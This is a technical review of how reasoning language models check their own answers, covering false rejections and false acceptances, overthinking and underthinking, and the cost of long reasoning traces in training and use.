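Suppose a reasoning model tries one path after another, and each path leads to the right answer with probability q. The model checks each answer up to m times. A check passes a right answer with probability a and a wrong one with probability b. If all m checks pass, the model stops and gives that answer. If any check fails, the model rejects the path and starts another.

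A path is right and passes every check with probability q·a^m. It is wrong and passes every check with probability (1 − q)·b^m. The sum of the two is the chance that a given path ends the search, so

accuracy = q·a^m / (q·a^m + (1 − q)·b^m)

expected number of paths = 1 / (q·a^m + (1 − q)·b^m)

The table uses q = 0.3, a = 0.9 and b = 0.3.

| Checks required | Accuracy | Expected paths | Chance that a right path fails | Searches that reject at least one right path |
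|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 2.1 | 10% | 6% |
| 2 | 79% | 3.3 | 19% | 16% |
| 3 | 92% | 4.2 | 27% | 25% |

Three checks bring accuracy to 92% here, even though fewer than a third of the paths are right. But checking makes the search longer, partly because the model has to replace good paths that it rejected.

Rejecting right answers lengthens the search, while accepting wrong ones shortens it but lowers accuracy more. If right answers pass each of the three checks only 60% of the time, accuracy falls to 77% and the search takes 11.9 paths instead of 4.2. If right answers pass 90% of the time, as before, but wrong ones pass 60% of the time, accuracy falls to 59% and the search takes 2.7 paths.

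A model that accepts wrong answers too easily can still search longer if it compensates with more checks. Each passed check multiplies the odds that the answer is right by a/b, which is 3 in the table but drops to 1.5 if wrong answers pass 60% of the time. The model then needs eight checks to reach 92% accuracy. A right path passes all eight only 43% of the time, so the model rejects more than half of its good paths to reach that accuracy.

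Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, analysed a related process in which a model checks each step of a solution and retries the steps it rejects. In the symbols used here, they proved that if the model can search for as long as it needs, checking raises accuracy exactly when a is greater than b. Even a weak check helps if it meets that condition. For a problem with one step, their formula for the expected length is the one above with m = 1. They consider false rejection the worse error when tokens are limited, because it uses them up.

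The illustration assumes that every new path has the same chance of being right. In practice, a run of rejected paths may mean the problem is too hard for the model and the next path will probably fail too. When Yu and colleagues allowed for this, false rejections had to be rarer for checking to help.

### Checks that share the same mistakes

The illustration also assumes that the checks are independent. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) makes the same assumption about its own checks, in which an 8-billion-parameter model judges each trace three times. If the verdicts are independent and all three must pass, the chance of accepting a wrong trace falls from b to b³. If one pass is enough, the chance of rejecting a right trace falls from 1 − a to (1 − a)³.

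When the same model runs every check, it may miss the same mistake every time. Suppose that 20% of wrong paths contain an error the model never detects, and that the other wrong paths pass each check with probability 0.125. A single check still passes 30% of wrong paths, as in the table, but accuracy with one, two and three checks is now 56%, 62% and 61%. The second check catches most of the detectable errors that the first missed, so a third mainly rejects right answers.

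Several experiments suggest that real models have such blind spots. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) used 37 models in experiments where models judged finished answers to problems in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. They measured the benefit of a judge as the accuracy of the answers it accepts minus the accuracy of all the answers. (With one check, the table above gives 56% − 30% = 26 points.) The benefit was smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when they judged answers from a different family of models. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers.

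Another possible reason for the small benefit, suggested by Lu and colleagues, is that strong models have usually checked their work before answering, so a separate check has less left to find. Words such as "wait" and "let me check" appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. This explanation is compatible with blind spots, since an error that survives one round of checking is more likely to be one the model can't see.

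*Verification Mirage* (2026) used a stricter test on questions about medical images. It compared how readily six models accepted their own wrong answers with how readily they accepted other models' wrong answers. After adjusting for how lenient each model was in general, all six were more likely to accept their own.

The evidence on stronger closed models is less clear. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which used difficult open-ended mathematics, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own responses than in any other model's. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's responses, so the errors in them may have been harder to spot.

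A model's answer and its check may share mistakes partly because models check an answer by solving the problem again. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) asked models whether a piece of reasoning was helpful and told them not to solve the problem, but they still tended to use their traces to solve it. If a model misreads a question the first time, a second attempt may repeat the misreading and appear to confirm the answer.

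### How often checks change anything

*First Try Matters* measured what happens after a model first states a possible final answer. The study collected 3,427 rollouts from each of eight open-weight models on five sets of math problems. Another language model marked every line that gave a possible answer, and human reviewers judged 94% of a sample of these marks correct. The researchers then compared each answer with the next one in the same rollout.

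More than 90% of the time, a model's next answer either stayed right or repeated the same wrong answer. For most models, the answer changed from wrong to right less than 2% of the time. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also counted checks of intermediate results, using four open-weight models and four sets of mathematics problems. They had GPT-5 label each step. Steps in which a model commented on its own reasoning often made up at least a third of the trace. For Qwen3-8B, 40% to 58% of these steps were re-checks, and the rest mostly changed the approach. Between 85% and 95% of re-checks only confirmed the result the model already had.

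The share of re-checks that found a mistake was therefore probably higher than in *First Try Matters*. The two studies defined a check differently, but it makes sense that checks made partway through a solution would find more errors than checks of a finished answer. An error in one line can make later lines wrong, and a model that catches it early may never write down a wrong final answer.

A check that confirms an answer can still be useful, because it gives the model a reason to stop. If a model's first answer is right nine times out of ten, even a perfect check can correct at most one answer in ten. The low rate of corrections is more worrying on hard problems, where more first answers are wrong. Long and colleagues found that checks mostly confirmed the answer on both easy and hard sets, and that reflective steps took up the largest share of the trace on MATH-500, which is easier than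 AIME. Models therefore don't seem to concentrate their checks on the problems where they are most likely to be wrong.

A fairer measure counts only cases where the current answer is wrong. *First Try Matters* reports this for two small models, one Llama and one Qwen, that the researchers had fine-tuned on reasoning traces. After a wrong answer, the next answer was right only about 4% to 6% of the time. This rate barely changed when the researchers varied the share of training examples that showed a mistake being corrected between 0% and 100%.

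Reinforcement learning also seems to mainly improve the first answer. The researchers compared two models before and after this training. The first answers of the 7-billion-parameter model became 7.7 percentage points more accurate, while the contribution of later reflection grew by 0.1 points. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the gains were 4.6 and 0.3 points.

Many later checks are unnecessary, but a few matter, and it is hard to tell which. Stopping Qwen3-8B at its first possible answer reduced token use by 29.9%, but average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Long and colleagues cut more selectively. Their method looked up similar re-checks from earlier traces and prompted the model to move on if those had rarely found a mistake. This used up to 20.3% fewer tokens at about the same accuracy.

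### Correct solutions that models ignore

These counts mostly show models confirming answers they already have. Researchers can test whether a model also rejects correct answers by inserting one into its reasoning trace. Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025) did this in *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, using the 2024 AIME problems and three open-weight models. Two were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the third, DeepScaleR-1.5B, was trained further with reinforcement learning.

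In one experiment, researchers split each reasoning trace at the words "Wait" and "Alternatively". At each split, they replaced the rest of the trace with "Alternatively" followed by a full correct solution, including its answer, as though the model had just written it. A model with good judgement should accept the solution and finish, but the models often continued for thousands of tokens, questioned the solution, and sometimes ended with a different answer.

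On one hard problem, no model settled on the right answer with any confidence, even with the solution in its trace. One model mentioned how little time it had left and then wrote "I think the initial calculation of 315 might be correct", nearly 3,000 tokens after the solution had given that number. In another case, DeepScaleR-1.5B reliably accepted the solution only when it came after at least 17 sections of the model's own reasoning. Perhaps the model needed that much work to follow the argument, but the researchers saw this pattern only twice.

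The experiment shows that models can fail to recognise a right answer, but it gives little evidence of how often they do so in normal use. Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues don't report an overall rejection rate, and they acknowledge that their way of inserting solutions may not match how the models reason. A model may distrust a solution just because its style is unfamiliar. The word "Alternatively" also presents the inserted solution as one option among several, and the earlier part of the trace may support another answer.

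Models also pass over right answers that they have produced themselves. *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (2025) examined reasoning models' attempts at Japanese riddles and counted cases in which the correct answer appeared in the trace but the final answer was wrong. The paper distinguishes these from cases where a model commits confidently to a mistaken idea. The two correspond roughly to rejecting a right answer and accepting a wrong one. The count of rejected right answers probably includes some that the model never seriously considered, because a word in a trace may only be a passing guess. Caldarella and colleagues found that in mathematics, too, answers that are right at one point in a trace often don't stay right.

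### Recovery from planted errors

Other evidence is more favourable to self-verification. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata found in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) that models usually recover from mistakes planted in their traces. They took traces in which nine open-weight models had solved a problem correctly, altered each trace at one of five points, and deleted everything after the change. The model that wrote the trace then continued it from there eight times. The problems included 600 from mathematics competitions and smaller sets from science and logic.

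Some changes were misleading, such as a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, or the opening of a trace about another subject. Others were noise, such as random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The researchers also tried two harmless changes, a correct step written by another model and a rewording of the whole trace so far. They counted a model as recovered if at least five of its eight continuations ended with the right answer. Most models recovered nearly every time. The strongest stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps separated by some of their own reasoning.

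Recovery took extra tokens. After a wrong step, traces were 9% to 32% longer than the originals for eight of the nine models. After a Wikipedia paragraph, they were 53% to 665% longer. The ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote several times as much after every kind of change, including a correct step, so its extra length had little to do with errors.

A correct step from another model added at most 14% for the other eight. In one example, the model responded to such a step with "Wait", checked it, and agreed that it was correct. This suggests that the long struggles in the experiment by Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues aren't a general reaction to correct text from another source. However, the problems in that experiment were harder for the models, and a complete solution requires a bigger change of direction than a single step.

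Doubt seems to help models recover from changes to their reasoning traces. In unaltered traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning. This share rose sharply after most changes and returned to normal within about five sentences. Rewording the trace instead removed many expressions of doubt. The models continued in the more confident style, and their accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change. Rewording also changed the style in other ways, so the loss of doubt may not fully explain the drop.

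The researchers then added "Wait" after each change on the logic problems. This helped most when the trace had wandered onto another subject, raising recovery by up to 20.5 percentage points. After a wrong step, it raised recovery by less than 1 point. Adding "Wait" helped models notice that they had left the problem, but did little to help them find a faulty step.

Planted errors are probably easier to catch than a model's own, because another language model wrote them and they interrupted solutions to problems that all nine models could solve. The OLMo-2 checkpoints showed the same difference.

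Reasoning models are also fairly good at finding mistakes in text they didn't write, even though they can overlook their own. Von Recum and colleagues gave models worked solutions and asked for the first wrong step. Across five kinds of task, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 found it 64% to 92% of the time, while GPT-4, an older model that doesn't write a reasoning trace, found it 17% to 62% of the time.

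### Signals of correctness inside the model

A model's internal activity may contain a better judgement than the one it writes down. The classifiers of Boppana and colleagues predicted which answer a model would give, whereas Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tried to predict whether the answer was right. They divided traces from six open-weight reasoning models into sections that each ended in an answer, checked the answers against the answer key, and trained a small classifier to make this prediction from the model's internal activity at the end of each section.

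They tested how often a classifier gave a right answer a higher score than a wrong one. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time, and most of the classifiers exceeded 70% on problems like their training problems. The classifier for a 32-billion-parameter model exceeded 90% on AIME problems. The scores were also well calibrated in most cases, meaning answers scored 0.8 were right about 80% of the time.

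On MATH problems, an 8-billion-parameter model used about 24% fewer tokens when it was stopped at the first answer the classifier scored above 0.85. It got 88.2% right, compared with 88.6% without early stopping. Raising the threshold to 0.9 saved 19% of tokens with no loss of accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of answers was less accurate for the same number of tokens, at about 82.5% compared with 87.4% for the classifier's rule.

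Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode whether an answer is correct but don't use this information well. In their survey, Hu and colleagues give the same explanation for long cycles of unproductive checking. They also describe a second possible trigger, a conflict between the model's first, intuitive answer and the result of its later reasoning.

But the classifier learned from answers already marked right or wrong, which the model doesn't have when it is solving a problem. The classifier might also be partly detecting how hard a problem is. Answers to easy problems are usually right, so a signal of difficulty would predict correctness fairly well without checking the particular answer. To rule this out, the researchers would need to compare right and wrong answers to the same problem.

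The signal also didn't carry over well to every new subject. For one model, a classifier trained on school arithmetic ranked right answers above wrong ones 80% of the time on MATH problems, but only 56% of the time on logic puzzles. If the signal tracked correctness in general, we might expect the classifier to do better on the puzzles.

### What SAGE shows about stopping

Huang and colleagues ran a search that needs no classifier or answer key on a distilled 7-billion-parameter model. To test whether the search's ranking by average probability matters, they compared it with a version that uses only the newest token's probability.

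| Method | Accuracy on 100 problems | Average response, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random sampling | 84% | 3,419 |
| Search by newest token | 79% | 2,129 |
| Search by newest token, ending only when the end marker ranks high | 89% | 2,609 |
| Search by average over the whole trace | 92% | 2,609 |

Searching by the newest token made responses short but less accurate, because it often ended traces too soon. It did much better when allowed to end a trace only if the end-of-trace marker ranked in the top half of possible next tokens. Searching by the whole trace didn't need this rule, since the marker usually ranked first there.

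Huang and colleagues infer that the model can tell when it has finished, but that ordinary sampling hides this ability. Sampling picks one token at a time and can't go back. Once the model has written "Wait" instead of the marker that ends its reasoning, it continues from text that leads to more checking, even if a trace that ended there would have had a higher average probability. A search keeps several versions and can return to the one that stopped. The researchers used this idea to build SAGE (Self-Aware Guided Efficient Reasoning), which extends partial traces one reasoning step at a time. They also used its traces as rollouts in training.

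The gain in accuracy may be smaller than it appears in the table, because it amounts to eight problems and the figure for ordinary sampling looks low. The Decoder's *Study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution*, a news report on the paper, gives a baseline of 91.6% for the same model on MATH-500. The smaller sample, the sampling settings or the limit of 10,000 tokens could explain the difference. The reduction in length is better supported, since the report gives a baseline of 3,871 tokens.

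A high average probability shows that the text was predictable to the model, not that the model judged the answer to be right. Clean solutions to problems the model can solve tend to be predictable, but a wrong solution might be just as predictable if the model consistently misunderstands the problem.

### Missing judgement and unused judgement

Whether models lack judgement or fail to act on it seems to depend on which of the two errors they make. Models appear fairly good at accepting their own correct answers. In *Hard2Verify*, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted about 93% of its own correct responses. In the traces from *First Try Matters*, most checks confirmed the answer, and the model kept going anyway. Much of the re-checking after a correct answer therefore looks like a failure to act on checks that confirmed it. In terms of the illustration, a is high but the model requires too many checks.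 The experiments with classifiers and with SAGE support this view, at least for mathematics problems that the models can usually solve.

Models tend to accept their own wrong answers, and further checks correct few of them, which suggests that the models lack the judgement to recognize their mistakes. Reinforcement learning may make this worse. Lu and colleagues compared Qwen models before and after such training and found that, when judging their own work, the trained models rejected fewer right answers but accepted more wrong ones.

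Yu and colleagues saw the same trade-off in models with only a few million parameters, which they trained from scratch to multiply numbers and check each step. GRPO with an outcome reward lowered the rate of false rejections and raised the rate of false acceptances. They attribute this to a limited token budget. Each false rejection uses up part of it, so reducing false rejections raises the reward more than reducing false acceptances. A model can reject fewer correct steps by becoming more lenient, without getting better at telling correct steps from incorrect ones. In some runs, the models also learned to check more often. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) similarly reports that ordinary training on answers barely improved a model's ability to catch errors during its reasoning, while training it to check improved that ability.

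If training makes models more lenient towards their own answers, rejecting correct answers outright probably accounts for less of the excess reasoning than repeatedly confirming answers does. Rejection may matter more on hard problems, where Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues saw models argue against solutions provided to them.

Much less is known about how well models judge a path before it has produced an answer, although they need that judgement to decide whether to abandon it. Zhang and colleagues tested one 8-billion-parameter model on MATH problems, using a classifier to predict whether its coming answer would be right. The classifier was about 69% accurate halfway through a section of reasoning and 79% accurate at the end. About 77% of the model's answers in that data were right, so always predicting "right" would have scored about as well as the classifier did at its best. The classifier's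 training gave extra weight to the rarer wrong answers, which tends to lower accuracy, but the result is still weak evidence that the model could recognise a good path before it was finished.

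## When more reasoning corrects an error and when it loses a right answer

Models judge their own work imperfectly, so further reasoning can correct a wrong answer or replace a right one. In tests on mathematics, the reasoning after a model's first answer usually raises accuracy slightly. Very long traces end in wrong answers much more often than short ones, at least partly because models both write more and fail more on hard problems.

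### Accuracy by trace length

Zhai and colleagues sorted each model's 450 MATH-500 traces by length, divided them into ten equal groups, and calculated the accuracy of each group.

| Model | Shortest tenth | Most accurate tenth | Second-longest tenth | Longest tenth | Average words in longest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0% | 93.3% | 62.2% | 44.4% | 4,525 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 84.4% | 91.1% | 51.1% | 24.4% | 4,727 |
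| QwQ-32B | 84.4% | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.3% | 7,074 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 93.3% | 100.0% | 68.9% | 84.4% | 8,898 |

DeepSeek-R1 did best with traces of roughly 250 to 320 words, and its accuracy fell by more than half in the longest tenth. Qwen3's accuracy, which Zhai and colleagues describe as essentially flat, was 100% in its second-shortest group of traces, 69% in its second-longest and 84% in its longest. Each group has only 45 traces, so the difference between 69% and 84% is seven right answers.

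The paper concludes that an unusually long trace is a sign of difficulty with the problem for DeepSeek-R1, but reflects style for Qwen3. It also cites as evidence that Qwen3's redundancy hardly varied between correct traces for the same problem, but that redundancy averaged 91%, so it had little room to vary.

The 8,192-token limit may also have made DeepSeek-R1's fall steeper, if it cut off some of the longest traces before they reached an answer.

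### Separating length from difficulty

Suppose a model solves 95% of easy problems and 40% of hard ones, regardless of how long its traces are. If 90% of its short traces come from easy problems and 90% of its long traces come from hard ones, the short traces will be right 89.5% of the time and the long ones 45.5%. A graph of accuracy against length would then look much like DeepSeek-R1's, even though length has no effect on accuracy.

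Comparing rollouts for the same problem removes this confound. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a method, credited to Raoof and Dimakis, that samples several responses to each problem and keeps the shortest. With 16 responses per problem on the 2024 AIME, this raised accuracy from 61% to 78% for a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, from 74% to 83% for DeepSeek-R1, and from 38% to 45% for QwQ-32B-Preview. A model's shorter attempts at a given problem are therefore more likely to be right than its longer ones.

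Comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same problem doesn't show whether stopping the longer ones sooner would have helped. An attempt that begins badly may run long because the model is stuck, and stopping it early would only produce the wrong answer sooner. Researchers can avoid this problem by cutting off one attempt at different points, making the model answer at each, and comparing its answers before and after the same stretch of reasoning. However, a forced answer may differ from any answer the model would have chosen to give. Researchers can also change how the model reasons, for example by making certain words less likely, and measure the effect on the same problems.

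### The wording of failed traces

Lee and colleagues looked for signs of overthinking other than length. They defined six signals that a simple program can find in the text.

| Signal | What the program looks for |
|---|---|
| Repetition | Short sequences of words that recur in separate parts of the trace |
| Hedging | Expressions such as "hmm", "not sure" and "hold on", per 100 tokens |
| Abandonment | Phrases such as "dead end", "let me try another" and "alternatively", in total |
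| Contradiction | Phrases such as "this is impossible" and "can't be right", in total |
| Recomputation | Numbers that appear at least three times in calculations |
| Length outlier | A response more than two standard deviations longer than average for its problem |

Abandonment was 4.1 to 4.3 times as common in wrong traces as in correct ones and predicted failure better than any other single signal, though part of that ratio arises because wrong traces are longer. The paper's appendix gives the same ratio for the word "alternatively" alone, so it is unclear whether the figure covers the other phrases.

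To control for length, Lee and colleagues divided 960 traces into fifths by word count. Nemotron-4B, a 4-billion-parameter Nvidia model, had written the traces for the 2024 AIME. With length controlled, right and wrong traces differed most clearly in their rate of recomputation. In the shortest fifth, wrong traces contained 14.6 recomputations per 100 words and right traces 4.9. In the next fifth, the figures were 9.9 and 5.2. The gap disappeared only in the longest fifth. Hedging stayed near 0.5 per 100 words in both right and wrong traces.

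Traces of equal length can still come from problems of unequal difficulty, so this comparison doesn't remove the confound. Recomputation also includes work other than re-checking. A model that tries one value after another in an equation will keep repeating numbers even if it never checks a result, and it is most likely to try values this way when it has no better method.

The length signal compares responses to the same problem. Lee and colleagues chose it because Nemotron-4B's responses to hard problems fell into two clusters. Responses under 2,000 tokens were right 88% of the time, while those between 10,000 and 25,000 tokens were right 0.6% of the time.

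### How often models lose a right answer

Caldarella and colleagues count any right answer the model gives when forced to answer partway through a trace. This produces higher rates of answer drift than Lee and colleagues' definition, which counts only answers the model commits to. By Caldarella and colleagues' measure, Qwen3 and InternS1, another open-weight model, each lost a right answer on a third of the 2025 AIME problems, and on 22% and 20% of GPQA questions, respectively. Stopping Qwen3 at its first right answer would have raised its AIME accuracy from 58% to 92%, but doing so requires the answer key.

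On multiple-choice questions, many of the right answers that a model reaches and then loses may be lucky guesses. Qwen3 got 44% of the GPQA questions wrong, and in half of those cases the right option had come up at some point. Two or three random guesses among four options would include the right one about as often.

Lucky guesses can't explain much of the AIME result, because the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Caldarella and colleagues found that, in models that read images, harmful overthinking was more common on questions with open answers (24%) than on multiple-choice questions (11%). They argue that the pattern should be the reverse if random changes of answer were the main cause. However, the two groups contain different questions, and a longer trace has more points at which a right answer could briefly appear.

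In the same models, roughly 100 steps after a trace first reached the right answer, the chance that its answer was still right had fallen to about 20%. Difficulty probably contributes to this drop too, because only long traces have another 100 steps to measure, and they tend to come from harder problems.

Stopping earlier didn't solve the problem. When Caldarella and colleagues ended each trace once the model's forced answer had stayed the same for five steps, accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%, and the reported rate of harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. The drop in accuracy suggests that the rule removed some useful reasoning, but the rise in the harmful rate is harder to interpret. Accuracy plus the harmful rate gives the share of questions on which the model had the right answer at some point, which is 76.6% for the full traces and 82.7% for the shortened ones. A shortened trace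 can't contain a right answer that the full trace lacks, so the two harmful rates probably come from different runs or definitions.

Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, calls the loss of a right answer an "Oops Moment", contrasting it with DeepSeek's "aha moment". The team saw it in rollouts while training the base model Qwen2.5-32B with an outcome reward. In one case, the model had a correct result, wrote "Wait, let me double check", added an irrelevant condition about "non-isomorphic cycle graphs", and changed its answer to 15. In another, it re-examined a valid solution and ended with 17. Qwen Pilot describes the pattern as prevalent, but two examples aren't enough to establish how often it happens.

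### What later reasoning corrects

A count of lost answers leaves out the errors that further reasoning corrects. *First Try Matters* measured the net effect by comparing the first answer in each rollout with the final one. Averaged over the eight models, accuracy rose by about 6 percentage points on OlympiadBench, 4 on MATH-500 and 2 on the 2025 AIME, but by less than 1 point on the 2024 AIME and on AMC, an easier competition. Some of the gain on OlympiadBench may come from problems that ask for every solution, where a first answer can be correct but incomplete.

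Accuracy fell in only 3 of the 40 combinations of model and problem set. The largest loss was 2.1 points, for an 8-billion-parameter distilled model on AMC. These are net figures, so a gain of 2 points could mean that the model corrected 2% of its answers and lost none, or corrected 5% and lost 3%. They are compatible with the high rates that Caldarella and colleagues report, because many of the right answers that researchers can force out of a trace are never written in it.

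Errors seem easier to correct early in a trace. *FoE* ("Forest of Errors", 2026) inserted text into Qwen3-8B's traces telling the model that it had made a mistake. The model usually corrected the mistake in its first solution to a problem. In later solutions, it appeared to correct the mistake but didn't in 64.2% of cases, and it refused or ignored the hint in 31.1%, so fewer than 5% of cases were real corrections. Position in the trace may not be the cause, because the mistakes that survive into later solutions may be harder to find.

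Rejecting a line of reasoning helps most when the model identifies what was wrong with it. Lee and colleagues compare two versions of Nemotron-4B on a geometry problem about circles that touch. The version trained with ordinary GRPO misinterpreted the figure, never rechecked its interpretation, and tried eight sets of values until it ran out of tokens. The version trained with the researchers' own method calculated a length of 24 where the problem implied 6, and wrote "That can't be". It then reconsidered how the circles touch and reached the correct answer, 293, in a little over half as much text.

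### The case for long exploration

In *e3*, Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that models should learn to search through many attempts within one trace, which they call in-context exploration. Extra attempts make failure less likely for a model that recognises a right answer, as in the three-action framework of Zhai and colleagues. Setlur and colleagues say that a model that can't recognise a right answer gains little from extra attempts and has to improve its first guess instead.

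In one experiment, researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks. In the number game Countdown, checking an equation is much easier than finding one. The model learned to make more attempts, and when trained with a limit of 512 or 1,024 tokens, it kept improving at limits 8 to 16 times as high. When multiplying long numbers, the same model rarely checked its work, and a sixteenfold increase in tokens raised accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. After fine-tuning on worked examples that contained checks, the model wrote longer responses during reinforcement learning and benefited more from a higher limit.

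Learning from failures contributed to the model's search, because penalizing short wrong answers makes it less likely to stop early. On Countdown, removing failed rollouts from the update kept the number of attempts from growing and lowered accuracy. The same penalties can cause overthinking, but here the extra attempts solved problems.

Setlur and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics, with a limit of 8,000 tokens on easy problems and 16,000 on harder ones. Accuracy rose from 35.5% to 43.8% on the 2025 AIME and from 22.2% to 24.7% on the 2025 Harvard–MIT tournament. The model kept improving up to 32,000 tokens, twice its training limit, while several other open-weight models gained almost nothing between 16,000 and 32,000.

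The benefit was smaller when the models had many tries. With 32 attempts at each AIME problem, the original model solved 65.2% of the problems at least once and the trained model solved 67.2%. Most of the improvement therefore came from solving in one attempt problems that the original model could already solve in several, which is still useful to someone who wants a single answer. The trained model also had extra training on mathematics, so longer exploration may not account for all of the improvement.

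### Leaving a path too early

Making more attempts doesn't help if the model drops each one before it can succeed. Wang and colleagues call this underthinking. The name can be confusing because a trace with this fault is usually long, with too much reasoning in total but too little on any one path.

*Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) studied QwQ-32B-Preview and two versions of DeepSeek-R1 on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. On the 2024 AIME, wrong responses contained 225% more tokens than right ones and switched between lines of reasoning 418% more often. For two conventional models, which don't write long reasoning traces, right and wrong responses did not differ significantly in length. *SmartSwitch* (2025) also found that premature switching was more common on harder problems and in wrong answers.

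A model that switches often between solution paths may be abandoning good ones, or it may just be unable to solve the problem. To find out which, Wang and colleagues gave two other reasoning models the correct answer and had them judge whether each path could lead to it. More than 70% of wrong responses contained a path that at least one of them rated as sound. In one response by QwQ-32B-Preview, the first of 25 paths was promising, but the model left it after 411 tokens, wrote about 7,270 more, and ended with a guess.

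The 70% figure is less impressive than it sounds because the judges made mistakes. In a test on 90 paths, they approved 18% of the wrong ones. If a response contained six wrong paths and the errors were independent, the judges would approve at least one of them 70% of the time. The judges also had the correct answer, which may have led them to approve paths that the original model couldn't have completed.

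A better test is to discourage the model from switching reasoning paths and see whether accuracy improves. Wang and colleagues did this without changing the model's parameters. They lowered the scores of words such as "alternatively" during the first 600 tokens of each path, which divided the odds of choosing them by about 20.

| Model | Problems | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Switching words before | Switching words after |
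|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | MATH-500, Level 5 | 83.1% | 83.7% | 12.6 | 5.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | GPQA-Diamond | 57.6% | 59.1% | 21.1 | 7.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | AIME 2024 | 38.3% | 44.1% | 16.1 | 13.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | AIME 2024 | 61.4% | 64.1% | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2024 | 73.8% | 74.8% | 13.8 | 5.7 |

Accuracy rose in every row, so at least some of the switching was harmful. But the largest gain came with the smallest reduction in switching words, and DeepSeek-R1 gained only 1 point even though the penalty removed more than half of its switching words. Many of the removed switches probably made no difference. When the prompt instead asked DeepSeek-R1 to complete every idea, its accuracy fell to 72.4%.

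These results are consistent with the case for long exploration. In Countdown, an attempt takes about a line, and the model can check it immediately by doing the arithmetic. An approach to an AIME problem may take thousands of tokens to produce anything the model can check, so a model that switches after 100 tokens is guessing that the approach won't work. How much another attempt helps depends on whether the model had good reason to reject the last one.

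### Tasks on which a trace helps

On some tasks, a model does better without a reasoning trace. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, studied this with 23 million statements in propositional logic, which combines simple true-or-false claims with words such as "and", "or" and "implies". They fine-tuned some models to write a proof before judging a statement true or false, and others to answer directly. They trained the models on statements with proofs up to the median length for their set, then tested them on statements with longer proofs.

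The title compares sets of statements to two kinds of loaf. A set like a boule, a round loaf, is broad and shallow, with many different statements that each take few steps to prove. A set like a baguette is narrow, with little variety, but its proofs can take a great many steps. Writing a proof generally helped on the broad sets, especially in larger models, while models that answered directly did better on the narrow ones. The gap reached 50 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter model on statements of the pigeonhole principle, whose proofs can be extremely long.

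The models that wrote proofs generally gave fewer wrong verdicts, but on deep problems they often reached no verdict at all. The Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a summary of the research published in November, attributes this to long traces diluting the information needed for the answer. This failure occurs while the model still has necessary steps to complete, unlike overthinking. It may also be less common in models trained by reinforcement learning, since Tong and colleagues had their models imitate ready-made proofs without practice in finishing their own.

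## What long reasoning costs in training and in use

Developers pay for long traces during training, when a model may generate hundreds of rollouts per step, and users pay for them with every question. The cost of training depends heavily on the few longest rollouts, because the training step usually can't finish until they do. The cost of use depends on the total number of tokens, and models differ so much in how many they generate that one with a lower price per token can cost more to run.

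### Waiting for the longest rollout

A model writes one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the GPUs have to read the model's parameters from memory again, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. The training update is faster because the rollouts are already complete, so the GPUs can process all their tokens together. Generating many rollouts in parallel makes up some of the difference, but in ordinary, synchronous training, the update can't start until the last rollout ends.

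Suppose 16 rollouts run in parallel, 15 of them 4,000 tokens long and one 32,000. The batch takes eight times as long as one of the shorter rollouts. In that time the 16 slots could have produced 16 × 32,000 = 512,000 tokens, but they produced only 15 × 4,000 + 32,000 = 92,000, or 18%. The batch would finish sooner only if the long rollout were shorter, and halving that rollout would halve the batch's time.

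In a large batch, a very long rollout is almost certain. If one rollout in 100 runs to the token limit, a batch of 16 has a 15% chance of containing at least one and a batch of 512 has a 99.4% chance. Long rollouts are more common than this in real runs. *SortedRL* (2026) describes a batch of 512 in which 80% of rollouts finished within 3,000 tokens, while 5% could run up to the limit.

*RollPacker* (2025) measured how long each stage of GRPO training takes for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with responses limited to 16,000 tokens. Generating rollouts took about 70% of each step, updating the model took 21% to 23%, and scoring the answers took the rest. Three quarters of the responses were no longer than about 1,100 tokens, but the longest reached the limit. For a much smaller model, *SRT* (2026) reports that generation took 65% of the time, averaged over four algorithms.

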